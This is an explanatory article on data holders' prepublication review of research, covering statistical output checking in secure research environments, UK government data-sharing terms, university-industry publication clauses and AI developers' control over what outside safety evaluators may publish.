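# Prepublication review by data holders and researchers' freedom to publish

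## What prepublication review is and the powers it can include

Prepublication review is a data holder's right to see research findings based on its confidential material before the researchers publish them. A data holder is an organisation that controls such material and decides who may study it. Examples include statistical offices, health services, drug companies, social media platforms and AI developers. A statistical office usually wants to make sure that no table reveals facts about a particular person or firm. Companies and some government bodies have gone further and asked for the power to comment on a paper, delay it, cut parts of it or block it.

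Prepublication review became a public dispute in AI in autumn 2026. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and its rival OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. In October, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* (Reuters, 2026) cited two people familiar with the talks who said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for their trade secrets. Medicine and official statistics have used prepublication review for much longer, and much of the vocabulary comes from those fields.

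### Why researchers go to the data

The detail that makes records useful also makes them risky to share. A hospital file without names still holds ages, postcodes, dates and diagnoses, and a few of those together can single out one patient. A data holder that sends copies to research groups loses control of them. If it makes the records too vague to identify anyone, researchers can no longer answer many questions. HDR UK's *Five Safe Framework* describes the central challenge with health data as enabling research while protecting privacy, and so earning public trust.

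The usual compromise is a trusted research environment, also known as a secure enclave. The records stay on a secure computing system, approved researchers do their analysis there, and nothing leaves unchecked. Many of these environments follow a scheme called the Five Safes, which began as a description of the Virtual Microdata Laboratory at the UK's Office for National Statistics, according to the Bennett Institute's *The 'Five Safes' Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023). Preen, Albashir and colleagues (2022), in *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs*, and the UK Data Service, in *What is the Five Safes framework*, define them in much the same way:

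- Safe projects: the holder approves research that makes appropriate use of the data and serves the public good.
- Safe people: researchers have the training and the authority to use the data.
- Safe settings: the computing system prevents unauthorised use, and data enter or leave only through approved channels.
- Safe data: staff remove or disguise identities and supply no more detail than the project needs.
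- Safe outputs: results leave only after someone has confirmed that they reveal nothing confidential.

HDR UK treats the five as adjustable controls and not as switches, so a stricter setting can make up for more detailed data.

Only the last of them deals with results. In output checking, a checker inspects each result that a researcher wants to take out and looks for disclosure risk, the chance that a published result reveals confidential information. *The Opensafely Output Checking Service*, from the Bennett Institute, describes checkers who may approve a file, require changes or reject it. Their criteria concern what the file would reveal, and are the same whether a result embarrasses or flatters the health service. The holder also decides earlier which projects count as safe, so it can refuse a project whose question it dislikes before there is any draft to review.

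### Model weights and why developers guard them

An AI developer's most closely held material is a model's weights, or parameters, the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. A large model has many billions of them. The weights and the architecture, which is the plan for combining the numbers, make up the model. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it outside the developer's filters and monitoring, and can retrain it to stop refusing requests. The developer cannot recall the copy. Some developers publish their weights anyway, and researchers who study those models don't need anyone's permission. The dispute about review concerns models whose weights stay private.

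Weight access is permission to work with a model's parameters, for example to inspect or retrain them, rather than only to send it prompts. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators who can see a model's internal state test it more effectively and are less likely to overlook a dangerous capability. It also describes the risks. Deeper access creates more opportunities for theft of the weights, tampering and reverse engineering. An evaluator who can retrain a model and examine its safety filters learns how to get past them. Someone who works for several developers in turn may unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next.

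A developer could address some of these worries with a version of the trusted research environment, and Charnock and colleagues discuss interfaces that let evaluators run analyses on a model's internals without taking the parameters away. But the analogy with patient records is limited, because publishing an average over ten thousand patients normally exposes none of them, while researchers may be studying exactly what a developer wants to keep private, such as how and why its model fails. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gives two reasons for withholding safety-relevant information from the public: some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

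### Five powers, from notice to veto

Prepublication review may give a data holder only the right to see a draft, or it may also let the holder decide whether the work is published at all.

The weakest power is notice. The holder receives a courtesy draft, or just a publication date, and can prepare its reply. The next is comment, which lets the holder point out errors and argue with the interpretation, while the researchers decide what to change. In practice the two can be hard to separate. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes sending four AI developers a courtesy draft a week ahead, expressly as notice, and then making minor edits after they commented. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose what amounts to a right to comment. They want companies to have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, with protection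 against undue influence on the conclusions.

A fixed delay goes further because it makes researchers wait, usually so that the holder can repair the problems they found. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. Other delays are open-ended. In its *CVE assignment policy*, OpenAI asks people who report security flaws in its systems not to publicise the details while it works on a fix, so the length of the delay depends on the repair and not on a set date. An open-ended delay can have the same effect as a veto when the holder alone judges whether the repair is complete.

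A redaction right lets the holder have particular passages removed before the rest is published, and its effect depends on what is removed. The research nonprofit Transluce agreed to roughly these terms for a six-week assessment at OpenAI. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI receives it in advance and may request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Disagreements go to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so no outside body settles them. Transluce may tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Such a published note, in which researchers state whether they removed material and whether their conclusions depend on it, is a redaction statement.

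The strongest power is the veto. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes contracts that required assessors to submit any publication for "review and approval in writing". Such a clause lets the holder block a paper by withholding approval, without having to argue that the paper is wrong or harmful.

Two other arrangements have similar effects but are not steps on this scale. One is the silent exit, a participant's right to leave a study before publication without the public being told. The developers in METR's 2026 exercise had this right. The other is a ban agreed before the work starts. For example, Transluce may not publish any results, even harmless ones, about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and nobody has to read a draft to enforce this ban.

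One holder can also use several of these powers at once. In a July 2025 survey of AI companies, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, listed publication arrangements ranging from free publication after a model's release to "findings remain internal". OpenAI selected four of them. Evaluators who tested a released model on their own could publish without approval, but they needed approval to publish results from testing before release. OpenAI also had the final say over which of the evaluators' findings went into the system card, the document on a model's behaviour and risks that accompanies its release. Outsiders seldom learn this much about the terms because, as Brundage and colleagues note, developers and evaluators nearly always negotiate them in confidential contracts.

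### Grounds and powers

The grounds on which a data holder may object to a publication do not determine what powers it has once it objects, but people arguing about prepublication review often treat the two as one question.

In output checking, the checker can block the release of a table, but only because of what the table would disclose. When researchers share a courtesy draft, the data holder may object to anything in it but cannot force them to act on its objections. Neither arrangement gives the holder much control over what the public learns about its conduct, because that would require a strong power that it could use on broad grounds.

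A ground for review can be broader than it sounds, depending on how the contract defines its terms. In 2025, OpenAI gave confidentiality and factual accuracy as its reasons for reviewing assessors' publications. The contract excerpts define confidential information to include unreleased models, their outputs, and any work that the assessor produced by using them. The confidentiality ground therefore covers all of an assessor's research that uses an unreleased model. For example, a failure rate measured on such a model is confidential, whatever it shows and however little it would help a competitor.

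Accuracy is also an awkward ground for blocking statements because a company will often sincerely believe that researchers who contradict its own figures are wrong. A power to block inaccurate statements then lets the company settle the dispute in its own favor. A right to comment carries much less of this danger, because the researchers can hear the objection and still publish.

Contracts can also exclude specific grounds for redaction. For its 2026 work at OpenAI, the evaluator Apollo Research accepted that the company may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). This exclusion is useful, but it leaves unclear how to tell a redaction made for secrecy from one made to protect the company's reputation. Even in a careful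 account of the security risks of deeper access, Charnock and colleagues mention reputational damage from publicity about a model's behaviour in the same sentence as leaks that would help attackers.

### An invented example

The following case is invented, and so are its figures. A developer states in its risk report that its model fails a certain safety test in 2% of cases. It then gives an outside team weight access, and the team finds that the model fails the same test in 30% of cases. The team's draft paper contains four things:

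- (a) the failure rates;
- (b) the prompts that cause the failures;
- (c) details of the model's architecture and training;
- (d) the judgement that the developer's risk report is wrong.

The developer has reasons to object to all four. Misusers could copy the prompts in (b), and competitors could learn from (c). The rates in (a) and the judgement in (d) reveal no method or design, but they may lose the developer customers and attract regulators' attention. The developer might also dispute (a) in good faith as inaccurate, for example if the team tested the model without the filters used in the public version.

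Removing one of the four parts can also weaken another. Readers who cannot see any of the prompts have to take the 30% on trust. If the developer got its 2% because it had trained the model on questions very like those in the test, the evidence for (d) would be in the training details, and removing (c) as a trade secret would leave the team's main charge unsupported. This kind of overlap occurs in practice. A person with knowledge of past dealings with AI developers told Reuters that what developers regard as crucial intellectual property can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, and that this leads to arguments and redactions.

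### How much access outsiders have

The invented team has access to a private model's weights, which is still rare for outsiders. In its 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked developers for the deepest access that any outside evaluator had received before a model's release. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI reported access with the safety filters off. OpenAI reported access to versions without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Neither chose the options for unrestricted retraining or for direct access to weights and internal activity, and xAI had commissioned no outside testing of the model in question. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that evaluators "rarely — if ever" received model internals. GovAI observed in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* in September 2026 that outside evaluations had mostly worked through external interfaces.

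Access has widened since then, mainly by bringing evaluators inside the companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, access like an employee's. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first assessors of this kind. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI under agreed limits. Transluce will be able to read models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

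Goodfire comes closest to having access to model weights, since its researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. However, its findings are primarily for OpenAI's staff, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Most of the evidence on how AI developers use review rights therefore comes from evaluators with access to other things, such as early or unfiltered versions of a model, its chains of thought, or the company's internal documents.

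## The case for checking outputs only for disclosure risk

The statisticians who run or advise trusted research environments take the narrowest view of how much say a data holder should have. They think the holder should check whether a result reveals confidential information and, if it does not, release it. They would leave researchers and their readers to decide whether the result is correct or welcome. *Setting up output checking processes* (Green, Kendal and colleagues, 2024), a guide for data services, allows a checker to point out a mistake in the statistics, but the researchers may ignore the advice and publish.

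One can hold this view without trusting researchers to protect confidentiality. Green and colleagues report that researchers are hard to persuade to do this work and tend to make mistakes when they do. They also judge the risk in a genuine research output to be very low, and note that the law rarely requires a check. Much of their case for checking rests on reputation, because organisations are more willing to deposit sensitive records, and the public is more willing to accept their use, when someone competent checks the outputs.

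### From request to release

The US Census Bureau and its partner institutions run a network of secure laboratories called the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers (FSRDC). *Disclosure Avoidance Review Procedures* (FSRDC, 2024) lists, in order, the steps every result must go through.

To take results out, a researcher puts them in one folder and the evidence that they are safe in another. The evidence includes the programs that produced the results, the number of people or firms behind each estimate, and a memo describing the request. Under *The Researcher Handbook* (FSRDC, 2026), researchers must type up even handwritten notes and submit them for clearance like any other output.

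An administrator at the laboratory confirms that the paperwork is complete, examines the results for disclosure risk and passes the request to a disclosure avoidance officer, who makes most of the final decisions. The officer refers difficult requests, such as those for a very large number of estimates or from a study of only part of a state, to a Disclosure Review Board. The board also writes the standard rules. British services usually have two people check each output. The University of Essex reports that two trained staff do this at the UK Data Service, and Green and colleagues recommend that the second person check only what the first has passed.

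Checkers may approve only part of a request. Green and colleagues want every rejection to explain what the researcher should change, and they find that a phone call often settles a doubt faster than email. The researcher then corrects the output and resubmits it.

After clearing the files, Census Bureau staff email them to the researcher with an approval number. The researcher must include this number in every paper or talk that uses the results, which lets the bureau trace a published figure to the request that released it. Each project also keeps a running count of the estimates it has taken from each sample, because the risk of someone reconstructing the records grows as more results come out.

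Turnaround times vary widely. In its 2024 procedures, the FSRDC told researchers to allow at least eight weeks for ordinary results; the figure in the 2026 handbook is six. Northern Ireland's health data service allows up to 20 working days, or five for a conference abstract, in the Honest Broker Service's *Researcher Output Checking Procedures* (2026). The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) quoted up to five working days during the pandemic, and in an undated newsletter, *Service updates*, it asked researchers to allow at least ten. These are planning times, not measured averages. Green and colleagues advise services against promising a long turnaround just to be safe, because response times lengthen to match the promise. Even a check confined to confidentiality can take longer than the week that METR gave AI developers with its courtesy draft.

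### What the checkers test for

The basic test is a threshold, the minimum number of people or firms that each cell of a table, and most other statistics, must describe. According to Ritchie (2023), in *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking*, three is the only value with a clear statistical justification. If a total covers only two people, each can subtract their own figure and learn the other's. Most organisations now use five or ten, which leaves a margin for error and makes it harder to learn anything by comparing tables. The ONS default is ten, partly because staff find it easy to apply.

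The Department for Education's *Statistical Disclosure Control Policy for DfE data* (2026) uses a threshold of ten for most counts of pupils and teachers in England. In an invented example, a researcher counts the permanently excluded pupils in three local authorities.

| Local authority | True count | Small count suppressed | Total recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| B | 31 | 31 | 31 |
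| C | 6 | suppressed | suppressed |
| Total | 83 | 83 | 77 |

Authority C's count is below ten, so the researcher suppresses it by leaving the cell blank or replacing the number with a symbol. If the original total stays in the table, any reader can still work out the count, because 83 − 46 − 31 = 6. The Department therefore requires the researcher to recalculate the total from the remaining cells. The total becomes 46 + 31 = 77, and the table no longer reveals C's count.

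A second table can reveal the count hidden in the first. Suppose the researcher also breaks the same pupils down by sex and reports 50 boys and 33 girls, 83 in all. Both counts are far above ten, so this table passes on its own. But a reader with both tables can subtract 77 from 83 to recover the six. Statisticians call this differencing. The Honest Broker Service requires researchers to check for it across all the tables in a request and any tables it cleared earlier.

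For data on children in need, the Department has another remedy, suppressing the next smallest count as well. In the example, that would remove B's 31. A reader who knew the true total would then learn only that B and C had 37 excluded pupils between them.

Differencing also works on averages. In Ritchie's example, 16 people in a village earn £49,125 on average. A researcher drops the highest earner as an outlier and reports that the other 15 average £32,400. All 16 earn 16 × £49,125 = £786,000 in total and the other 15 earn 15 × £32,400 = £486,000, so the highest earner earns £300,000.

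No service can rule out differencing, in which someone subtracts one published figure from another to reveal a confidential one. *Understanding output checking* (Green, Ritchie and Smith, 2020), a report for the EU's statistical office Eurostat, calls the problem unsolvable in theory because any past or future publication might supply the missing figure. Comparing a new table with each of 1,000 earlier ones takes 1,000 comparisons, and comparing it with every pair of them takes almost half a million. Services therefore compare new outputs only with a manageable set, such as recent outputs by the same researcher.

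Checkers also look for dominance, where one contributor accounts for nearly all of a total. Suppose twelve firms in a town have a combined turnover of £970 million. The largest has £900 million, the second has £60 million, and the other ten have £1 million each. The total passes a threshold of ten contributors. However, the second firm can subtract its own £60 million and conclude that the largest firm's turnover is at most £910 million, which is only about 1% above the true figure.

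The usual safeguard is the p% rule. In Green and colleagues' version in the Eurostat report, the checker leaves out the two largest contributors, adds up the rest, and requires the sum to be at least p% of the largest. Here the rest come to £10 million, or 1.1% of £900 million, so the total fails if the service has set p at 10. Nobody can spot dominance from the published total alone, because the test needs the underlying figures. According to the 2024 guide by Green and colleagues, services omit this test more often than any other.

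Some results reveal something about every member of a group, however large. If a study reports that every student surveyed had tried cannabis, it reveals that anyone known to have taken part has tried it. Other results of this kind, such as a table showing that no 16-year-old has a degree, are harmless because they are what anyone would expect. A checker has to know what the numbers mean to tell the two apart.

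### Rules, principles and partial automation

Rules-based checking applies absolute limits, so a count of nine fails a threshold of ten, whatever it describes. This suits official statistics, where an agency publishes the same kinds of table repeatedly, but researchers transform and subdivide data in ways that the people writing the rules can't foresee. A strict rule will block some harmless results and let through some revealing ones.

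Under principles-based checking, the same limits are rules of thumb. Researchers may ask for exceptions, but only rarely, and they must show that the output reveals nothing confidential and matters to the research. The Eurostat report found that by 2020 most European research data centres claimed to work this way, with France as an exception. Green, Kendal and colleagues argue that rules-based services also make exceptions, but informally, so researchers may be treated unequally without knowing why.

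In *Runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens*, Alves and Ritchie say that the evidence contradicts some agencies' fear that the principles-based approach costs too much. The title refers to four kinds of request. "Runners" are routine outputs that simple tests can handle, and they make up most of the work. "Repeaters" need some human interpretation, "strangers" need an experienced statistician, and "aliens" are requests the service should not receive, such as one to take out the raw records. Sorting requests this way lets a service's experts spend their time on the few that need them.

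The SACRO (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs) project built free software for the routine part of output checking. A researcher adds a short prefix to the usual command for a table or statistical model. The software produces the result, immediately tests it for disclosure risk and marks it as a pass, a fail or a case for review. It can suppress small cells and recalculate the totals, and it lets the researcher attach a reason for requesting an exception. The checker then sees the results in a viewer that highlights the doubtful cells.

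A person still makes the decision. Preen and colleagues explain that a pass means only that an output has met a minimum set of tests, and that the software does not yet look for differencing. The software could therefore pass both tables of excluded pupils in the example above. In *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, Smith, Albashir and colleagues report a trial at the Grampian Data Safe Haven in Scotland, where staff ran the software on past projects and found it as accurate as a human checker. The paper gives no error rates, so it is hard to judge how reliable the comparison is.

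SACRO also has tools for trained machine-learning models, which can retain details of individual records. The tools test whether a model leaks these details by attacking it, then produce a risk report for the staff. The ONS avoids this risk by not letting researchers export model files. These precautions protect the people in the training data, whereas a similar check on research with an AI developer's weights would look for design secrets and working attack prompts.

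### Why the guidance leaves quality alone

The 2024 guide tells services to check for disclosure risk, not statistical quality, and to clear statistics rather than whole papers. It draws on the literature, its authors' experience and a workshop with 20 people from 15 organisations.

Green and colleagues argue that researchers may take less care over the quality of their work if checkers vet it, although they have only anecdotal evidence that this happens. Judging whether a study of wages or cancer survival is sound also takes different skills from spotting a table cell that covers too few people, so a service that offered both kinds of check would need staff with both sets of skills. It would also struggle to enforce its judgments about quality, because it can hold back a table but has little control over what the researchers later write about it.

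The guide also says that government departments are especially likely to expect a quality check, as they may be sensitive about results or comments on their activities. This is probably the most important point for researchers' freedom to publish, because a department that dislikes a finding can nearly always describe its objection as a concern about quality.

Some practitioners disagree because they see sloppy statistics as a sign that a researcher may also be careless with the data, and because they think junior researchers benefit from advice. The guide partly accommodates them by allowing checkers to consider quality where it affects confidentiality. Problems with quality and confidentiality often occur together anyway. For example, an average based on three people is both weak evidence and a disclosure risk.

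The choice between checking statistics and checking whole papers is closer. A paper shows the checker exactly what the public will see, including remarks that could identify someone in a table, such as a statement that all the highest earners are lawyers. Researchers who submit only statistics can add such remarks after clearance. They also tend to request more outputs, which creates more opportunities for differencing.

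Papers contain a lot of text that has nothing to do with disclosure, and they often omit the raw counts that a checker needs. Results also appear in talks, drafts and journal revisions, and it is unclear whether each version would need a new check. A service that requires papers must either give up software like SACRO or find a way to match the cleared statistics to the text. Green and colleagues prefer checking statistics, mainly for practical reasons. This also protects researchers, because a checker who never receives the paper cannot object to its argument.

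All this is more practitioners' judgement than tested fact. Much of it comes from one group at the University of the West of England, whose members also led the SACRO project.

### How neutral the check is in practice

The checker often works for the data holder. At the FSRDC, only authorised Census Bureau staff can clear results. Some of the numerical limits they apply are confidential, so outsiders cannot always verify that a refusal followed the rules. The bureau also wants to avoid the perception of disclosure, because people who believe their data have leaked may stop answering surveys. That worry is reasonable, but it could lead the bureau to refuse results that would not disclose anyone's data.

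Green and colleagues found little evidence that checkers favour some researchers over others. They say that services have not agreed on what to measure about their checking, so any bias would be hard to detect. They do recognise that a checker may have an incentive to overprotect.

How much this matters depends on who bears the burden of proof. Ritchie contrasts services that refuse an output until no meaningful risk remains with services that release it unless someone can show a meaningful risk. In the first kind, a checker can answer every reassurance with another "what if". Ritchie recommends that checkers instead describe the chain of events that would lead to a breach and ask whether it is plausible. This also makes it harder to use confidentiality as a pretext, because the checker must give a specific scenario that the researcher can dispute.

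Exceptions require a judgement about content. A researcher who wants to publish a small count from Department for Education data must explain why it is essential to the research, and the department makes the decision rather than the ONS staff who do the routine checking. If the research criticises the department's policies, the department would then be judging how important a piece of the evidence is.

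Even a rule applied fairly can hide important findings. Under the Department's policy, researchers must in most cases suppress cells that show 0% or 100% of a group. If every pupil in a group failed an exam, the rule could remove that result, while it might allow a failure rate of 90%. It would treat a 100% pass rate the same way, so it does not favour the Department. But the Eurostat report acknowledges that such results can be among the most valuable. Its example is a finding that nobody in a poor former mining area earns more than €20,000 a year, which is important but also reveals something about every resident.

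The same disclosure control policy contains a restriction that has little to do with identifying anyone. Researchers must agree not to use certain exam data from 2020 and 2021 "for accountability purposes", because the Department had publicly promised not to hold schools and colleges to account for those years' results. The promise may have been fair to the schools, but the clause limits what researchers may use the data to argue.

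#### Keeping to the approved project

Many services also check that results fall within the approved project. The FSRDC will not release results that it considers outside the approved topic. A researcher with a new idea can apply to widen the project, but the bureau rarely agrees, and never more than twice per project. In Britain, ONS officers check that outputs match a project's aims, according to ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance*.

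Data holders have a legal reason to check that outputs stay within the approved topic, since they granted access for a stated purpose. But the boundary of a topic is rarely clear. For example, a team approved to study whether a training scheme raises wages might find that the agency running the scheme has been miscounting the people who complete it. The agency could say, with some justification, that its record-keeping was never part of the project.

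Green and colleagues doubt that checkers can effectively judge whether an output is within a project's scope. They know of two outputs that were out of scope, and both were on obviously different subjects. They point out that in a project on low pay, a checker could hardly object to any figure on wages, training, housing or commuting. They recommend that services ask researchers to confirm that their work is in scope and do nothing more than hold occasional reviews if there is evidence of a problem. This would remove most of the opportunity to object to an unwelcome finding by calling it out of scope.

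#### Reviews by third parties

Some organisations that supply data to a research service want to see the results before the service releases them. Green and colleagues advise the service to ask such a supplier whether it claims a right to refuse release, and whether it is looking for confidentiality risks, misuse of the data or "concerning findings". They want the supplier's role to be advisory as far as possible, with a fixed time to respond. If the supplier raises confidentiality concerns, the service should ask where the service's own checks fall short.

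The International COVID-19 Data Alliance (ICODA) allowed a wider review in its *Output Review Process 2.0* (2021). Its disclosure review took two weeks. An optional "results review" added two more, during which reviewers looked for unexplained anomalies and, in exceptional cases, reran the analysis. Organisations that had contributed the data could be among the reviewers. ICODA left responsibility for scientific integrity with the lead researcher. Such a review may catch real errors, but it also gave contributors a chance to question results on grounds other than confidentiality before anyone else saw them.

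### What the agencies put in writing

The Eurostat report found that the UK and Hungary tell researchers that the check is for confidentiality, not research quality. The guidance in most other countries did not discuss this.

The Census Bureau comes close to saying the same. The FSRDC handbook states that research papers do not go through the official review that would make them Census Bureau products. Every paper must carry a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and that the bureau has reviewed the work for "appropriate access, use, and disclosure avoidance protection". The disclaimer makes clear that the bureau does not endorse the conclusions, but it does not rule out interference with them, and a review for appropriate "use" could be broad. The bureau has a much broader rule for its own information products, *Statistical Quality Standard E3*, which requires review and approval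 before release, even for journal articles and conference papers.

The disclaimer had a practical use in 2026, when a new order specified which disclosure-protection methods the bureau may use. The Data Foundation's *Accuracy Access and Confidentiality Census Leadership Addresses the Disclosure Avoidance Order* reports that the order did not cover research-centre work carrying the disclaimer, although a review of joint projects was still under way. The Census Project's *Standard Deviations* (2026) reports that the bureau's leaders gave a similar assurance about working papers.

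The Department for Education's policy describes the job of ONS checkers as making sure that an output is "non-disclosive and maintains the confidentiality of the data used". That wording does not expressly rule out comments on conclusions. An older ONS page, since replaced, gave the same purpose but required researchers to submit everything they planned to publish, including the "words around the data". Checkers therefore read the researchers' interpretation even though their task was narrow.

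The clearest guarantee of freedom to publish covers a single dataset, which links school and criminal justice records. The Department for Education and the Ministry of Justice see publications ten working days ahead, but researchers are "free to publish all results/findings without interference" as long as they keep to the agreement and the law. The Department's general terms for data that it shares under its own legislation are stricter. Unless their agreement already lists publication as a permitted use, researchers need the Department's prior consent to publish any analysis, even after the ONS checkers have found nothing disclosive.

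## The case for advance sight and a short delay without a veto

Some data holders want more than a disclosure check but less than a veto. They want to read findings before the public does, and sometimes time to act on them. Supporters would give the holder notice, a chance to comment and perhaps a fixed delay. After that the researchers would publish, whatever the holder thought of the results.

### What a data holder can add

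The holder's staff often know things about the data that outsiders do not. England's Department for Education first collected records on individual children in need in 2008–09, and the first year's collection covered only six months. If social workers in one area took on 1,000 children every month, the records would show 6,000 children in the first year and 12,000 in the second. A researcher who did not know about the short first year might report that the number had doubled, and an official who read the draft could correct the mistake in one email.

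In this case the researcher should not need the email, because the Department for Education explains the short first year in its published rules. It also warns that some councils had trouble supplying complete figures in the first three years. Good documentation reaches researchers before they spend months on an analysis. In *Processes*, the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation recommends that departments give detailed guidance on safe and unsafe uses of their data and support researchers throughout a project. Advance sight is most useful for catching errors that nobody thought to warn researchers about.

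Advance sight also helps the data holder give a better reply when reporters ask for one on the day of publication. An official who has had time to study the paper can say which parts the department accepts and what it will do about them, while an unprepared press office is less likely to say anything useful.

Supporters also expect holders to share more data if they know that published findings will not surprise them. The regulator found that departments worry about damage to their reputation, and about outsiders misunderstanding the data and publishing mistakes. It describes the requirement to publish all findings as a potential barrier to sharing. The Institute for Government (2023), a think tank, argues that working more closely with outside researchers would give tax officials early sight of relevant research and help them interpret it. If a few days' notice persuades a department to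 open a dataset, researchers have given up little. This bargain is plausible, but the regulator's account rests on what departments and researchers told it, and does not show that departments with advance sight share more.

### What UK departments require

In 2016 the Department for Education began to demand 48 hours' notice of any research based on the National Pupil Database, which then covered almost 20 million pupils. According to Schools Week's *Academics must show research to government two days before publishing*, the department told researchers that it did not want to be "caught off guard" by questions about work its staff had not seen, and that checking or approving the results was not its role. A spokesperson gave the reporters a different reason, saying the department wanted to make sure that researchers had not breached confidentiality or other rules. Advance notice is enough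 to prepare for questions, but a confidentiality check achieves little unless the department can stop a paper that fails it.

The department's 2026 rules set different terms for different data.

| Data | Minimum notice | Consent to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Most data shared under the department's own legislation | 2 working days, or as early as possible | Required, unless the agreement already permits publication |
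| Records on children in need or in care | 10 working days | Required in writing, with the same exception |
| Linked school and criminal justice records | 10 working days | Not required |
| Data shared under the Digital Economy Act 2017 | 72 hours, 5 working days or 10 working days, depending on the dataset | Not part of the notice rule |

Only the last two rows describe advance sight without a veto. In the first two, the department can still refuse consent despite the notice period. Such approval requirements are not unusual. *Conditions of Use*, a form for describing datasets in the ONS's secure service, lists "Publication output approval required" among its few options.

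The tax authority, HMRC, lets approved researchers use tax records in a secure facility called the Datalab. Their work must be independent and intended for publication or for use by other departments. HMRC's public guidance sets no period of advance sight. The detailed terms are in contracts, and HMRC's *Datalab announcements* set out a plan to introduce revised ones from April 2026. An older HMRC paper describes a narrow check, in which staff examine research reports before publication to prevent accidental disclosure of a taxpayer's identity. The terms for students are broader. Under *IDG70200*, a page of HMRC's staff guidance, the department may correct any part of a student's report before publication. This goes beyond comment because it lets the department settle the final wording.

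### Agreements between universities and companies

Companies that work with universities have a more specific reason to ask for time, because an invention must be new to qualify for a patent and a paper that describes it too early can destroy the company's claim. The British government's Lambert Toolkit, a set of model contracts for joint research, is meant to reconcile this need with the universities' charitable duty to spread knowledge. According to the UK government's *University and business collaboration agreements*, all but one of the model contracts allow academics to publish, subject to a delay or, in exceptional circumstances, a ban. The exception is for contract research, where the company pays full market rates and owns the results, and academics may not publish them. The contracts are starting points, and the parties negotiate the time limits.

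The UK government's *Model Collaboration Agreement 4A* (2018) shows how the usual arrangement works:

1. The university tells the company which of the company's results or background information it plans to publish. It does so 30, 60 or 90 days before it submits the paper.
2. The company has 15 or 30 days to object in writing.
3. If the company needs time to seek a patent or similar protection, it can delay publication for an agreed maximum number of months, which run from its objection.
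4. If the company does not object in time, the university may publish. The parties can make an exception for confidential information that the company brought to the project.

The last step protects researchers from a company that does not answer. But if the company objects on day 30 and the parties have agreed a maximum delay of three months, the university may have to wait about four months from its first notice.

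The same clause also contains a veto, which a researcher who looked only at the time limits would miss. The company can block publication of its own confidential results if nobody can patent them or if it has chosen not to. How much this covers depends on which results belong to the company, and one suggested definition includes any result directly related to the "characteristics" of materials the company supplied. Suppose an AI developer used this wording and listed a model's weights as its materials. A finding that the model fails a safety test in 30% of cases would then describe a characteristic of those materials. The finding would belong to the developer, count as confidential and be impossible to patent, so the developer could block its publication.

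UIDP, a membership body for universities and companies, similarly says that companies want to be able to delete their own confidential information from a paper, but that a delay long enough to file a patent application generally resolves their concern about timing. Few safety findings contain an invention that anyone wants to patent, so an AI developer that asks for a delay needs another reason. The most persuasive is that it needs time to repair a fault.

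### How a disclosure check grows

The COVID-19 data alliance ICODA followed its disclosure check with an optional review of the results. An organisation that had contributed data could insist on this review, according to *Output Review Process* by Testa, Postlethwaite and colleagues. The panel that assessed the proposal could also recommend it, and one of the listed grounds was the potential for controversial results.

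Under the checklist, reviewers had to do ordinary quality control, warn the contributor if publication might cause controversy, and have the contributor do a "sense check" and "validation" before the paper came out. If the reviewers wanted changes, the researchers had to make them and go through the review again. The results stayed inside the secure system until the reviewers approved them.

Each addition is easy to defend, because contributors know their data and a mistake about a COVID-19 treatment could do harm. But a reviewer can always ask for one more test of whether a result is sound, so the review can continue indefinitely. A team that had to resubmit could wait longer than the two weeks ICODA allowed. Controversial results also received more scrutiny than welcome ones, so an error in a reassuring paper was more likely to be missed, even if every reviewer acted in good faith.

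Green and colleagues expect outside contributors to be more defensive than the data service's own checkers, and suggest offering the contributors training. They also recommend that contributors have only an advisory role. The service could then release a result over a contributor's objection, so the extra review would not become a veto.

### Deadlines in software security

Software security has the best-developed system of delay without a veto. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, for example to take over someone's phone. Researchers who find one usually tell the vendor, the company responsible for the software, before they tell the public. This practice is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Its supporters disagree about who should choose the publication date.

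For more than a decade, Google's researchers let software vendors decide how long to delay publication of a flaw. Google Project Zero (2019), a list of questions and answers that has since been updated, reports that many fixes took over six months and that some flaws were never fixed. Project Zero is a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. It now sets a deadline and publishes once that passes, whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw.

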